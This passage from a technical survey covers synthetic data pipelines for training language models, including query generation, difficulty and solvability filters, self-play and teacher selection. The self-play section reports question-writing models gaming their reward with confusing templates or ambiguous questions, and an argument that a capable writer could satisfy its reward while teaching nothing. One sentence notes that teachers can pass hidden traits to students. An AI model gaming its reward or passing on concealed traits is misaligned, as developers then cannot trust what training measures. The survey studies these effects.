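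Here p is the probability under the generator in training, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and k sets how strongly training keeps the generator close to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the generator makes the rewritten question more likely relative to the original.

Two generators trained in this way wrote 2 million questions, which Ding and colleagues filtered down to 1 million. DeepSeekMath 7B averaged 58.4% on four maths tests after training on the resulting dataset, and 46.9% after training on NuminaMath, a collection of exam and generated problems. But the NuminaMath responses came from a different source. When Ding and colleagues used their own response model to answer the NuminaMath questions, the score rose to 57.1%. The new questions therefore accounted for about 1.3 of the 11.5 points, and the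 new responses for the rest. Compared with MetaMath's questions, answered by the same model, the new questions raised the score by 8.3 points.

In *Rethinking Data Synthesis*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of the loss by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 15,000 general instruction examples twice, once with the loss on both queries and responses and once with the usual loss on responses only. Each version then wrote about 25,000 new query-response pairs, starting from the opening words of a user's turn. For each version, they trained a small student model on the original 15,000 examples plus the filtered new pairs.

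| Student's training data | Average over six tests |
|---|---|
| Original examples only | 45.8% |
| Plus pairs from the generator with the usual loss | 45.2% |
| Plus pairs from the generator with the loss on both halves | 47.2% |

Training the student on the generator's pairs with the usual loss made it slightly worse than adding no new data. The gains are small and averaged over only two runs, so their direction is more trustworthy than their size.

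Chen and colleagues also found that a query generator can be trained on too much data. With 300,000 original examples available, a generator trained on a subset of 15,000 produced data that raised the student's average from 53.7% to 54.3%, while data from a generator trained on all 300,000 lowered it to 53.0%. They measured how similar each generated query was to its nearest original. The generator trained on all the examples wrote queries close to what the student already had, and the one trained with the usual loss wrote queries too far from the originals. The useful queries were between these two in similarity.

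Later generators aim at harder problems. *ScaleDiff* (2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter generator on difficult problems only, again with the loss on the problem alone. The generator in *PromptCoT 2.0* (2025) takes a set of concepts, writes a rationale for how a problem might combine them, and then writes the problem. Human-written problems don't come with such rationales, so the training alternates between finding better rationales for known problems and training the generator on them (expectation–maximisation). Models with 7 billion parameters, trained only on the generator's queries, performed competitively with models trained on human-curated ones.

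### Comparing the sources

Few experiments compare these sources on equal terms. The closest is by Jiang and colleagues, who had Llama 3 70B write 100,000 examples with each method and trained Llama 3 8B on each set. The scores average five measures from four instruction-following tests.

| Method | Where the query comes from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 7.3 |
| WebInstruct | Questions found on web pages | 10.0 |
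| Backtranslation | A model's guess at what a page answers | 13.7 |
| Magpie | An empty user turn | 24.2 |
| Web Reconstruction | Requests to rewrite a page, or queries it would answer | 28.2 |

Jiang and colleagues devised the winning method and built their own versions of its two web-based rivals. They fed all the web methods the same documents, 70% of them general web pages. This favors a method that can use any page over WebInstruct, which has to find exam sites first. The tests favor polished answers in an assistant's style, which puts backtranslation at a disadvantage because its responses are raw web text.

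The ranking of the methods is much less clear on six other tests, which cover knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. Llama 3 8B averaged 50.2% before fine-tuning, 49.4% after Magpie data and 51.0% after Web Reconstruction. The choice of model to write the responses also mattered more than the choice between the top two methods. Having GPT-4o-mini answer Magpie's queries raised Magpie's instruction-following average from 24.2 to 30.0, a larger difference than the four points between Magpie and Web Reconstruction.

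An empty user turn is probably the easiest way to get everyday requests, while documents or topic lists are probably better for subjects that users rarely ask about. Writing queries from documents also helps because the document sometimes contains the answer.

### SynthLLM: documents and concepts together

Qin and colleagues combine documents with topic lists in a system called SynthLLM, and use it to measure how much it helps to add more generated data. The data is for post-training and covers only mathematics.

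Qin and colleagues took their documents from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. To pick out the maths pages, they first had a model write examples, such as exam papers and textbook chapters, based on GLAN's syllabi. They trained a simple classifier to tell these examples from random pages and used it to make a first selection. GPT-4o then scored the selected pages, along with a random sample of others, from 1 to 10 for relevance, clarity and language. The researchers trained a new classifier to predict the scores and kept pages above 6.5. Two rounds of this gave about 520,000 documents.

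A model can write questions from a document at three levels. At level 1, it copies any questions in the document and writes more based on the content, much as in WebInstruct and NaturalReasoning. At level 2, it lists the document's topics and key concepts, such as "arc length of a curve", then chooses two or three of the concepts and writes a question that needs them, with the document as reference. Ten concepts give 45 pairs and 120 triples, so one page can support many different questions even if it contains none.

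Level 3 combines concepts from different documents. Every topic and key concept becomes a node in a graph, and a link joins two nodes that appear in the same document. *MathScale* (2024) had already used a graph of this kind, with concepts taken from seed questions instead of web pages. The weight of the link between nodes u and v is

w(u, v) = log( freq(u, v) + ε )

where freq(u, v) is the number of documents that contain both and ε is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. To sample a set of concepts, a program walks at random from node to node, and the chance of stepping from u to v is

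p(u → v) = exp(w(u, v)) / Σ exp(w(u, v′))

with the sum over all the neighbours v′ of u. The exponential cancels the logarithm, so the chance is simply proportional to the number of shared documents. If "probability" appears with "combinatorics" in 60 documents, with "statistics" in 30 and with "geometry" in 10, the next step goes to them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Common combinations come up often, and unusual ones still come up.

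Each walk starts at a topic, takes one or two steps to related topics, then one step to a key concept and three or four more among the key concepts. The program finds the two documents whose concepts overlap most with the resulting set, measured as the number of shared concepts divided by the number that appear in either the document or the set. A model then writes questions that combine two or three concepts from different topics, using both documents as reference.

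Mistral Large wrote the questions and Qwen2.5-Math-72B answered them, with no check on the answers. After Qin and colleagues removed duplicates and anything that overlapped with the tests, the dataset had 7.4 million examples, with about 2.3 million from level 1 and 2.6 million each from levels 2 and 3. Level 1 produced fewer because models kept extracting the same questions from different pages.

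Llama 3.1 8B trained on all of them scored 71.3% on MATH and averaged 54.9% on six maths tests. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct averaged 54.2%, and an 8B model trained on the 14 million examples of OpenMathInstruct-2 averaged 50.3%. A strong maths model wrote SynthLLM's answers, which probably accounts for part of that lead. The levels differ less than their design might suggest, with a 3-billion-parameter model averaging 37.8% after level 1 alone, 39.6% after level 2 and 40.3% after level 3.

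### How many questions one document can give

The stronger evidence for recombining concepts comes from a test by Qin and colleagues that used a fixed set of documents. They picked 2,000 documents at random and used levels 2 and 3 to generate 25 to 150 questions per document, for datasets of 50,000 to 300,000 questions. For comparison, they used level 1 to extract about 6,500 questions from the same documents and expanded those to 300,000, once by rewording as in MetaMath and once with personas. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset.

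Levels 2 and 3 gave better models, and their accuracy was still rising at 150 questions per document, whereas accuracy with rewording and personas had levelled off. At 300,000 questions, each of the 6,500 originals had about 46 variants, and a model learns little from the forty-sixth variant of a problem that it didn't learn from the first few. Levels 2 and 3 could draw on new combinations of concepts. The test covers only one subject and one model size. Rewording might have kept improving accuracy for longer with more originals, but its dependence on them is a limitation of the method.

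### The scaling law and its plateau

To predict what still more data would do, Qin and colleagues trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on growing subsets of the dataset, from 100,000 examples up. They fitted the results with a formula that earlier researchers had proposed for fine-tuning:

L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

- **L(D)** is the error rate on MATH, in percent, after training on D tokens of generated data.
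- **E** is the error that remains however much data the model gets. It depends on both the model and the data.
- **B** sets how much error the training can remove.
- **β** sets how fast the error falls. Once D is large, ten times the data divides the gap between L and E by 10^β. For the 1B model β is 0.34, so ten times the data cuts the remaining gap by a factor of about 2.2. The two larger models share a higher value.
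- **D_l** stands for what the model already learned in pretraining, as if it had seen some of this data before.

With no generated data, D is zero and the error is B/D_l + E. For the 8B model, B/D_l is 56.3 and the projected error suggests that E is around 16, so the formula gives a starting error of about 72%. Without D_l, the formula would give an infinite error at zero data, even though the model can already do some maths. Qin and colleagues found that this simpler version fitted their results badly.

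They fitted the curves for the 3B and 8B models to the smaller datasets and then checked them against the full one. The predictions were close to the measured accuracies of 60.0% and 71.3%. They then extended the curves much further:

| Model | Measured at 4.5 billion tokens | 50 billion | 300 billion | 1 trillion | 4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 60.0% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
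| 8B | 71.3% | 78.6% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 83.2% |

The paper's main finding, that gains diminish near 300 billion tokens, comes from the projected part of this table. Qin and colleagues' largest dataset had about 4.5 billion tokens, so the projected plateau is at about 67 times the largest size they trained on. The successful check covered roughly a twofold increase. The curves are also based on only one benchmark, MATH.

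In the projections, the 3B model overtakes the 8B model at 1 trillion tokens and leads by more than a point at 4 trillion. A model would not normally outperform one more than twice its size trained on the same data, so at least one of the curves is probably wrong at those token counts.

It's also unclear where the data would come from. At about 600 tokens per example, 300 billion tokens is roughly 490 million questions, or around 950 for each of the 520,000 documents. The test with fixed documents went up to only 150 questions per document.

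## Checking that new queries are solvable, hard enough and new

SynthLLM's questions went into training with no check on their answers. Many newer pipelines first screen out generated queries that are broken, trivial or near-copies. It makes sense to run the checks that take the least compute first, in this order: format, duplicates and overlap with test sets, solvability, difficulty and novelty.

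### Format, copies and test questions

A program can check format using almost no compute. It checks that the output contains one complete question and, if training needs an answer key, one final answer that software can compare. For programming tasks, it can also run the code and discard any that crashes.

The next check is for copies, both within the new set and between that set and the benchmarks used to test the model, since test questions in the training data would inflate the model's scores. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement for Frontier Reasoning Data Synthesis*, fixed the versions of their benchmarks before screening. They removed exact duplicates and confirmed overlaps, and matched questions by wording and by meaning to flag possible paraphrases for review. Questions that only shared a concept didn't count as overlapping. They screened the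 finished questions as well as the seeds, since overlap can also arise during generation, for instance if the generating model reproduces a test question from memory.

In *MindLoom*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) trace each generated question to the dataset that supplied its seed and delete the question if that dataset is also a source of test questions. This catches heavy rewrites that text matching would miss, but not test questions that the model recalls.

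### Does the question have the answer on file?

In *Hermes*, Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026) trained small models to split a hard problem among fresh copies of themselves. To get problems with several parts, they joined existing problems with known answers. One example joins problems whose answers are 342, 7 and 2,000, and asks for the remainder when the sum of those answers is divided by 1,000. The new answer, 349, follows by arithmetic.

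Claude Sonnet 5 then rewrote each joined problem to read naturally, which could change the mathematics. To detect this, the same model attempted every problem five times before the rewrite and five times after. Li and colleagues rejected a rewrite if all five later attempts failed, or if the success rate fell to a third of its earlier value or less. A problem solved five times before the rewrite therefore had to be solved at least twice after it. Of 1,141 problems, 708 (62%) passed.

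Some of the other 38% were sound. Suppose the model solves a problem 30% of the time both before and after a faultless rewrite. All five attempts at the rewritten problem will fail with probability 0.7⁵, about 17%, so the check discards about one such rewrite in six. The sound problems lost this way are mostly hard ones.

A question written from scratch has no earlier success rate to compare with. For *CHIMERA* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote PhD-level problems and answers on 1,179 topics. A problem was kept only if GPT-5 and a second OpenAI model, o4-mini, both judged it well posed and its answer correct. Because GPT-5 also wrote the problems and both judges come from the same company, they may miss the same errors.

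### Difficulty as a success rate

A problem's difficulty depends on who is solving it, so developers measure it with the student itself. The student attempts the query N times, and each attempt scores r = 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and r = 0 if not. The success rate is

s = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

In the usual form of reinforcement learning with checkable answers, each attempt then gets an "advantage", its score minus the group's average:

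Aᵢ = rᵢ − s

Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to its size. With eight attempts per problem, the advantages are:

| Correct attempts | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
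| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

When the student fails a problem on all eight attempts, or solves it on all eight, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the attempts. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call this the "zero-advantage trap" in *MagicBeanStalk*. They keep a problem only if the student solves it on one to seven of the eight attempts and at least one correct attempt finishes within the token limit.

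This check matters most for reinforcement learning, where the developer supplies no written response and the student has to learn from its own attempts. In supervised fine-tuning, a good written response teaches something at every token, even on a problem the student usually gets right. MindLoom, which produces data for fine-tuning, therefore keeps problems that a model solved on all three attempts and drops those it never solved, since they have no correct response to train on. CHIMERA uses some of its unsolved problems in reinforcement learning. A problem qualified if the model that wrote the solutions never reached the recorded answer but the fine-tuned student did within eight tries.

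A middling success rate doesn't prove that a problem is sound. The right answer to the pen problem with the discount is $6, but suppose the generator's answer key wrongly has $8. If a careless student writes $8 on two of eight attempts, the problem looks usefully hard, and training on it makes the wrong answer more probable. The difficulty filter therefore can't replace the solvability check.

Lu and colleagues measured how much of an existing collection is useful. They pooled about 78,000 maths problems from public datasets and had gpt-oss-120b attempt each one eight times, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. The model solved only 12.2% of the problems between one and seven times, 6.3% never, and the remaining four fifths every time. This measurement could take up to 20 billion tokens (78,000 × 8 × 32,000), which is a good reason to run the checks that need less compute first.

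Training confirmed that the other 88% contributed little. Reinforcement learning on the full mixture raised the model's average on eight maths benchmarks by 1.1 points, from 61.2%, while training on the filtered problems alone raised it by 5.8 points.

A problem's difficulty label depends on the student model and its token limit. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-5-nano with gpt-oss-120b on 15,470 problems, 32% moved between the categories "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved". Raising gpt-oss-120b's limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share it never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%, because many of the "hard" problems only needed longer answers.

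Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate of how often a student can solve a problem. A student that solves a problem 90% of the time will get all eight right with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the filter will often discard a problem the student could still learn from. Eight attempts can misjudge hard problems too. Lu and colleagues took about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times out of eight and gave the unchanged model eight more attempts at each. It solved 9.5% of them at least once.

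### Growing new problems from hard seeds

Filtering can only select from existing problems, and it discards the hardest ones, which show what the student model can't yet do. Lu and colleagues used those problems as seeds instead. They gave a strong teacher model each hard problem with its verified solution, asked for new variants, and filtered the results.

This direct method produced 2,494 candidates from about 1,250 seeds, but only 31.7% passed the difficulty and length checks. It gave about 0.6 usable problems per seed, and more than half the seeds gave none. Many of the variants just changed the numbers or setting of the same problem.

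Their remedy, MagicBeanStalk, breaks a hard problem into parts and builds a new one with the same structure. Suppose the seed problem is to find the remainder when the number of ways to tile a very long strip with dominoes is divided by 7. The teacher model breaks it into up to three easier problems that teach the skills needed to solve it. One might be to find a rule that gives the count for each strip from the counts for shorter ones, and another to work out how the remainders of such a sequence repeat. If worked solutions to these problems don't help any of a group of student models with the seed, the teacher tries a different breakdown. Each easier problem can then be broken down the same way, up to three levels deep.

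The teacher then works upwards, writing harder variants of the simplest problems, such as counting strings of As and Bs with no three As in a row, and combining them the way the original parts fitted together. The result might ask for the remainder when the number of such 500-letter strings is divided by 11. A solver needs the same chain of reasoning as for the seed, but can't reuse its answer. At every level the pipeline drops problems that the weakest student solves too easily, and the final problem must pass the one-to-seven test.

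The idea rests on a small experiment. Lu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b 98 hard problems, each with one simpler problem of this sort and its solution. The model solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy on them rose from 0% to 46.9%.

From the same seeds, MagicBeanStalk produced 3,370 candidates and 42.8% qualified, which is a little over one per seed. About three quarters of the seeds gave at least one, against 43.8% with the direct method. Some of this could come from spending more computation per seed, so Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 64 seeds with the direct method's budget raised to slightly more than MagicBeanStalk's:

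| Seeds that gave a problem which | Direct, larger budget | MagicBeanStalk |
|---|---|---|
| kept the seed's reasoning | 61 | 52 |
| was substantially new | 29 | 45 |
| the student solved 1 to 7 times in 8 | 56 | 48 |
| met all three conditions | 13 | 28 |

More sampling fixed the difficulty, where the direct method even came out ahead, but not the novelty. A model judged the reasoning and novelty.

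Training on MagicBeanStalk's problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average accuracy on the eight benchmarks from 61.2% to 69.8%, while training on the direct method's problems raised it to 66.8%. Much of that gain comes from learning to finish within the limit of 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000, the model averaged 75.9% before training and 77.4% after. On 47 harder competition problems, training still raised accuracy from 16.2% to 27.1% with the larger limit.

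Some of the answers were wrong. Three strong models checked a sample of 150 of the maths problems and unanimously rejected 8% of the answers. At least two of the three confirmed only 80%, though the models may have got some of the hard problems wrong themselves.

The evidence for novelty is weaker in Hermes. Li and colleagues added either 500 of their joined problems or 500 reworded ones to the training set. The student scored 47.3% with the joined problems, 45.6% with the reworded ones and 46.3% with neither. Repeated runs varied by one or two points, so the ranking could be due to chance.

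### Building difficulty in

MindLoom also works from solved problems, and starts at the end of the solution. From the last steps it writes a small question that supplies everything else as given. It then removes one of the givens, so that the solver has to work it out, and repeats this until it is back near the original problem. For example:

1. What is the area of a circle of radius 5?
2. A right triangle has legs of 6 and 8, and a circle passes through its corners. What is the circle's area?
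3. The legs of the triangle are the two roots of x² − 14x + 48 = 0. What is the area of the circle through its corners?

The answer is 25π each time, and each version adds one piece of reasoning. Shen and colleagues call such a piece a "thought mode", and collected them from 58,526 problems in maths, science and other fields. To write a new problem, the system starts from a simple question, finds thought modes that could apply to it, and has a model add them one at a time. It is more likely to choose modes it has rarely used, which keeps it from relying on a few common types.

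A solver failed at least one of three attempts on about half of the generated questions, and all three on roughly 35%. Shen and colleagues discarded those 35% and fine-tuned several small models on 9,230 examples. The largest, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, averaged 53.9% on five science and medicine tests before training. It reached 57.2% after training on DeepSeek V3.2's solutions to the original problems, and 61.6% with MindLoom's problems. Without the filter, it scored 46.6%, lower than before training. The maths results are harder to interpret, because three of the four tests have only about 30 questions and no training dataset is consistently best.

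Zhang and colleagues' system revises its own process for generating problems. Its "harness" consists of the problem-writing model's prompts, its order of work and a library of techniques for making problems harder. Each round starts from the previous round's problems. When the generating model fails to solve a sound draft problem, another agent creates a new technique that exploits the weakness, and the technique can be used immediately. After the round, the agent proposes a revised harness, and the system tests it against the current one.

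A revised harness must produce harder problems without lowering the share that are valid. Its cost may be at most 1 + 1.5(d − 1) times the old harness's cost, and never more than 1.5 times, where d is the solver's accuracy on the old harness's problems divided by its accuracy on the new ones. If accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, d is 1.2 and the new harness may cost up to 30% more.

Over 14 rounds on 150 seeds in maths, coding and science, the accuracy of a fixed solver, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fell from 100% to 54.8%. In a separate comparison on 50 seeds, it fell to 50.0%, against 73.5% when the harness stayed the same. But accuracy also falls when more problems have wrong reference answers, and Zhang and colleagues did not report how many candidates were valid. The training results are reassuring on this point. A 27-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 of the maths problems rose from 56.3%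 to 62.5% on APEX, a set of very hard competition problems. They did not train a model on problems from the unchanged harness, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from revising the harness.

Average difficulty is an imprecise target because a student model can be weak in one area and strong in the rest. In their survey of reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues describe SwS, which finds problems on which a student's accuracy stays low and gets worse as training continues, then generates new problems aimed at those weaknesses.

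### Self-play

Self-play also trains the question writer. One copy of a model writes problems and gets a reward that depends on how another copy does on them. The solver trains on these problems, and as it improves, the writer has to find harder ones.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to both propose and solve tasks based on short Python programs, without any human-written problems. The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then tries to solve one of the three kinds of task that Ye and colleagues also used, such as predicting the output. Because Python produces the answers, every valid task has a reliable one. The model's reward for proposing a task is 1 − s, where s is its success rate at solving the task, or zero when s is 0 or 1.

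R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues published the same year, has no such key. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct. With p as the share of attempts that give this answer, the reward, as *Learning What to Practice* (2026) sets it out, is

reward = 1 − 2 · |p − ½|

| Share of attempts (s or p) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
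| 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only R-Zero aims for problems that split the solver's attempts evenly. Absolute Zero's reward is highest for a task that the solver gets right just once. The writer can't safely aim that low, though, because a very hard task often ends at 0 of 8 and earns nothing. If the true success rate is q, the expected reward over eight attempts is

(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸

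This is largest at q ≈ 0.26, so the best strategy is a task that the solver gets right about one time in four.

Without any human-written problems, Absolute Zero improved two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points on maths by training them only on their own coding tasks. On maths and coding combined, the method scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-curated problems. Training the question writer also helps. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which applies self-play to optimisation problems, the average score over six benchmarks fell from 81.6% to 75.1% when the question writer was not trained.

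The main weakness found since is a lack of variety. In experiments with R-Zero, *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the writer settles on a few templates that reliably confuse the solver, and that the solver stops improving early. R-Zero penalises repetition, but *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two gaps. The penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so the writer can return to old ones, and it compares wording, so two questions that need the same reasoning can pass as different. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found a related problem in Absolute Zero, where the model's outputs grow less varied during training, though more slowly if the writer stays fixed.

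R-Zero's reward also can't distinguish a hard question from an ambiguous one. If a question has two reasonable readings, the solver's answers may split evenly between them, which earns the question writer the maximum reward. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. This gives a richer signal, but there are still no reference answers to check against.

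*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that difficulty is ill-defined when a query has no checkable answer, and that the model writing the queries may swing between trivial tasks and impossible ones. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a third model as a judge, so the quality of the training depends on how good the judge is.

### From questions to whole tasks for agents

An agent's task needs an environment, such as a simulated airline with a booking database and a refund policy, and tools that work in it. The task is solvable if some sequence of actions allowed by the rules reaches the goal.

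In *Search Self-play* (2025), a model writes questions that an agent must answer by searching. Almost none of the early questions passed validation, but about half did by the end of training. When the researchers penalised badly formatted questions, the model stopped producing valid ones altogether. The agent's reward still kept rising, because the agent was overfitting to a pool of old questions.

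*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable question writer could keep the solver at the ideal success rate while teaching it nothing useful. Chess doesn't have this problem, since both players have to win by the same rules. The argument is theoretical, but the narrow templates in R-Zero look like an early form of the problem.

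Yang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Don't Know*, keep the question writer outside the game and steer it with test results. Their system, EvoSyn, keeps a list of task properties it can vary, such as the user's goal, the policy involved and the number of tool calls. After each round of training, it tests the student and shifts effort to the weak areas. It can also add a property to the list. For instance, the student may fail refund tasks because of the arithmetic, or because the policy requires actions in a certain order, and more refund tasks of the old kind wouldn't help. A strong model then carries out each new task, and a checker keeps the task only if the tool calls are valid, the policy is followed and the goal is reached.

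On two benchmarks for tool-using agents, an 8-billion-parameter student trained with EvoSyn completed 77.8% of tasks on average, 13.3 points more than with the best competing way of generating data. The student had already reached 70.9% after one round, before any feedback, so about half of the lead apparently comes from how tasks are constructed and checked. The training set grows with every round, which may also explain some of the later gain.

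## Generating responses and checking them

A sound query is enough for reinforcement learning, because the student writes its own attempts. Supervised fine-tuning also needs a response to each query, so the developer has to choose a model to write the responses, decide how much reasoning they should contain, and find a way to catch bad ones.

### The student as its own writer

In STaR, the 2022 method by Zelikman and colleagues, the student wrote its own training responses to questions with known answers. The student was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Each round has four steps:

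1. The prompt shows the model a few examples with hand-written reasoning, and the model writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. A program keeps each response whose answer matches the known one.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The hint doesn't appear in the training example.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the responses they kept, and that model writes the responses in the next round.

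Step 2 is rejection sampling with one attempt per question. On its own, it yields examples only for questions the model can already solve, so the method uses hints to add harder ones. The hints raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%, but on GSM8K only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

Hints can seriously damage a model that already reasons well. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B write traces for 935 maths problems under several prompts. They kept only traces with the right answer and fine-tuned the same model separately on each prompt's traces. The table gives its accuracy after each fine-tuning on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

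| Prompt used to write the traces | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Problem only | 95.1% |
| Answer shown, with a request to reach it | 78.9% |
| Answer shown, with a request to derive it first | 90.7% |
| Answer shown, for a final check | 93.7% |

Asking for reasoning that reaches a given answer lowered scores by 27 points on problems from AIME, a hard competition for American high-school students. Most of the drop came from the request itself, since showing the answer did little harm when the prompt asked for something else. Traces written towards a known answer tend to state it early and then justify it. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of these traces, compared with 27% of traces written from the problem alone. The student model learned to do the same, and was also more likely to run out of tokens before finishing.

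These results are consistent with STaR's. Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and CommonsenseQA, where STaR's hints helped most, is a multiple-choice test. GPT-J also had much more room to improve than Qwen3-8B, which scored 95.2% before any training and 95.1% after training on its own unhinted traces.

### Choosing a stronger teacher

The alternative is to train the student on responses from a more capable teacher model. Microsoft's Orca (2023) was an early attempt to copy a teacher's explanations as well as its answers. Microsoft took queries from an existing collection of tasks and told the teacher to think step by step or justify its answer. ChatGPT wrote about 5 million responses and GPT-4 about 1 million. The 13-billion-parameter student scored more than twice as high as Vicuna, a model of the same size, on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

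DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did the same with long reasoning traces in January 2025. It had trained its R1 model to reason by reinforcement learning, then used R1 to generate about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six smaller open models on them. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, it reached only 47.0%, so imitating good reasoning apparently worked much better for the small model than learning it through reinforcement learning.

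The best-scoring model isn't always the best teacher. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than a thousand controlled experiments covering each step of building a reasoning dataset. Student models trained on traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B did better than those trained on traces from R1, although R1 itself scored higher on the target benchmarks.

A teacher model may also have to suit its student. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this without queries by giving several models an empty prompt and fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B on 5 million tokens of each model's output. The student improved most when trained on its own text. Text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation, came next, ahead of text from the newer and stronger Qwen3-8B. Text from a Llama model of similar size to the student helped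 least and often did harm.

A direct test did not support the explanation that students learn best from text to which they already assign high probability. Two sets of text that were almost equally likely under the student had opposite effects on it. The students in these experiments had at most a billion parameters and the gains were small, so the ranking may not hold for large models learning from long traces. A close match between teacher and student can also be a risk, because a teacher can pass hidden traits to a student built on the same base model.

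### Twelve teachers or one

A developer who can't tell which teacher will suit a student can use several. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, compared one teacher with up to twelve while keeping the number of traces the same. They tested the students after a further stage of reinforcement learning, since many developers now use fine-tuning mainly to prepare for it. One of their measures is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If it solves the problem with probability p each time, this is

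pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts on average, its pass@64 on that problem is 73%, so pass@64 mostly reflects whether the model can solve a problem at all.

Qwen3-4B's pass@64 on puzzles it had not trained on was about 18 points higher with twelve teachers than with one. In another test, students learned from puzzle solutions and were then trained with reinforcement learning on maths. Their average accuracy on MATH-500 was 34.1% with one teacher and 65.1% with twelve.

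The second comparison probably overstates the benefit. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, measured the same base model at 36.1% on a sample of MATH before any training. The test conditions differed, but the one-teacher student seems to have learned almost nothing, so the result may reflect a bad training recipe as much as the value of variety. Some of the advantage could also come from better teachers, since the twelve included three models with 32 billion parameters, while the single teacher had 8 billion.

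A separate experiment removes that problem by using a single teacher, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, to write a large pool of solutions. A program labelled each step as one of ten types, such as computation, verification or backtracking, and described each solution by how often each type occurred and which types followed which. From this pool, Zhang and colleagues picked one set of solutions that differed widely by this description and another set that were similar. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on the varied set scored 3.4 to 6.2 points higher on pass@8 over ten maths benchmarks than the student trained on the similar set.

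A deliberately uniform set is easy to beat, so the researchers also compared their method on three public datasets with random selection and with several ways of choosing varied data that need more computation. Their method scored higher in every comparison, by 1.2% to 10.8% in relative terms.

They suggest that varied solutions leave the student with more problems that it solves only some of the time, which are the only problems ordinary reinforcement learning can learn from. Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 35 of 64 problems (54.7%) and the other student on 30 (46.9%), a difference of only five problems.

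### How much of the reasoning to include

A response can be a bare answer, a short explanation or a long trace that includes false starts. In STaR, a model trained on bare answers did much worse than one trained on reasoning. Yu and colleagues compared explanations of three lengths on five maths benchmarks.

| Student | Before training | About 430 tokens | About 1,340 tokens | About 9,060 tokens |
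|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 22.8% | 42.8% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 19.9% | 39.2% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 13.3% | 29.2% | 30.3% |

The shortest solutions hardly helped and made Llama worse. They came from a public collection, while Qwen3-4B wrote the other two sets, so the first jump in accuracy reflects a change of writer as well as length. The second step is a fairer comparison because Qwen3-4B wrote both sets. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points for the Qwen3-4B student and 7.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but the traces were nearly seven times longer, and after training on them the Qwen3-4B student wrote about 12,200 tokens per answer instead of 1,500.

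The results of training on long traces also depend on the loss. Some researchers replace the usual loss for each token, −log p, with −p. The gradient of −log p is 1/p times that of −p, so a token that the student gave a probability of 0.01 has a gradient 100 times as large under the usual loss. On the shortest solutions, switching to −p raised Qwen3-4B's score from 22.8% to 37.4%, perhaps because the unlikely tokens there are mostly noise. On the longest traces, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's score from 46.4% to 17.0%. Yu and colleagues argue that the unlikely tokens in long traces are often the important ones, where the reasoning backtracks or tries something else.

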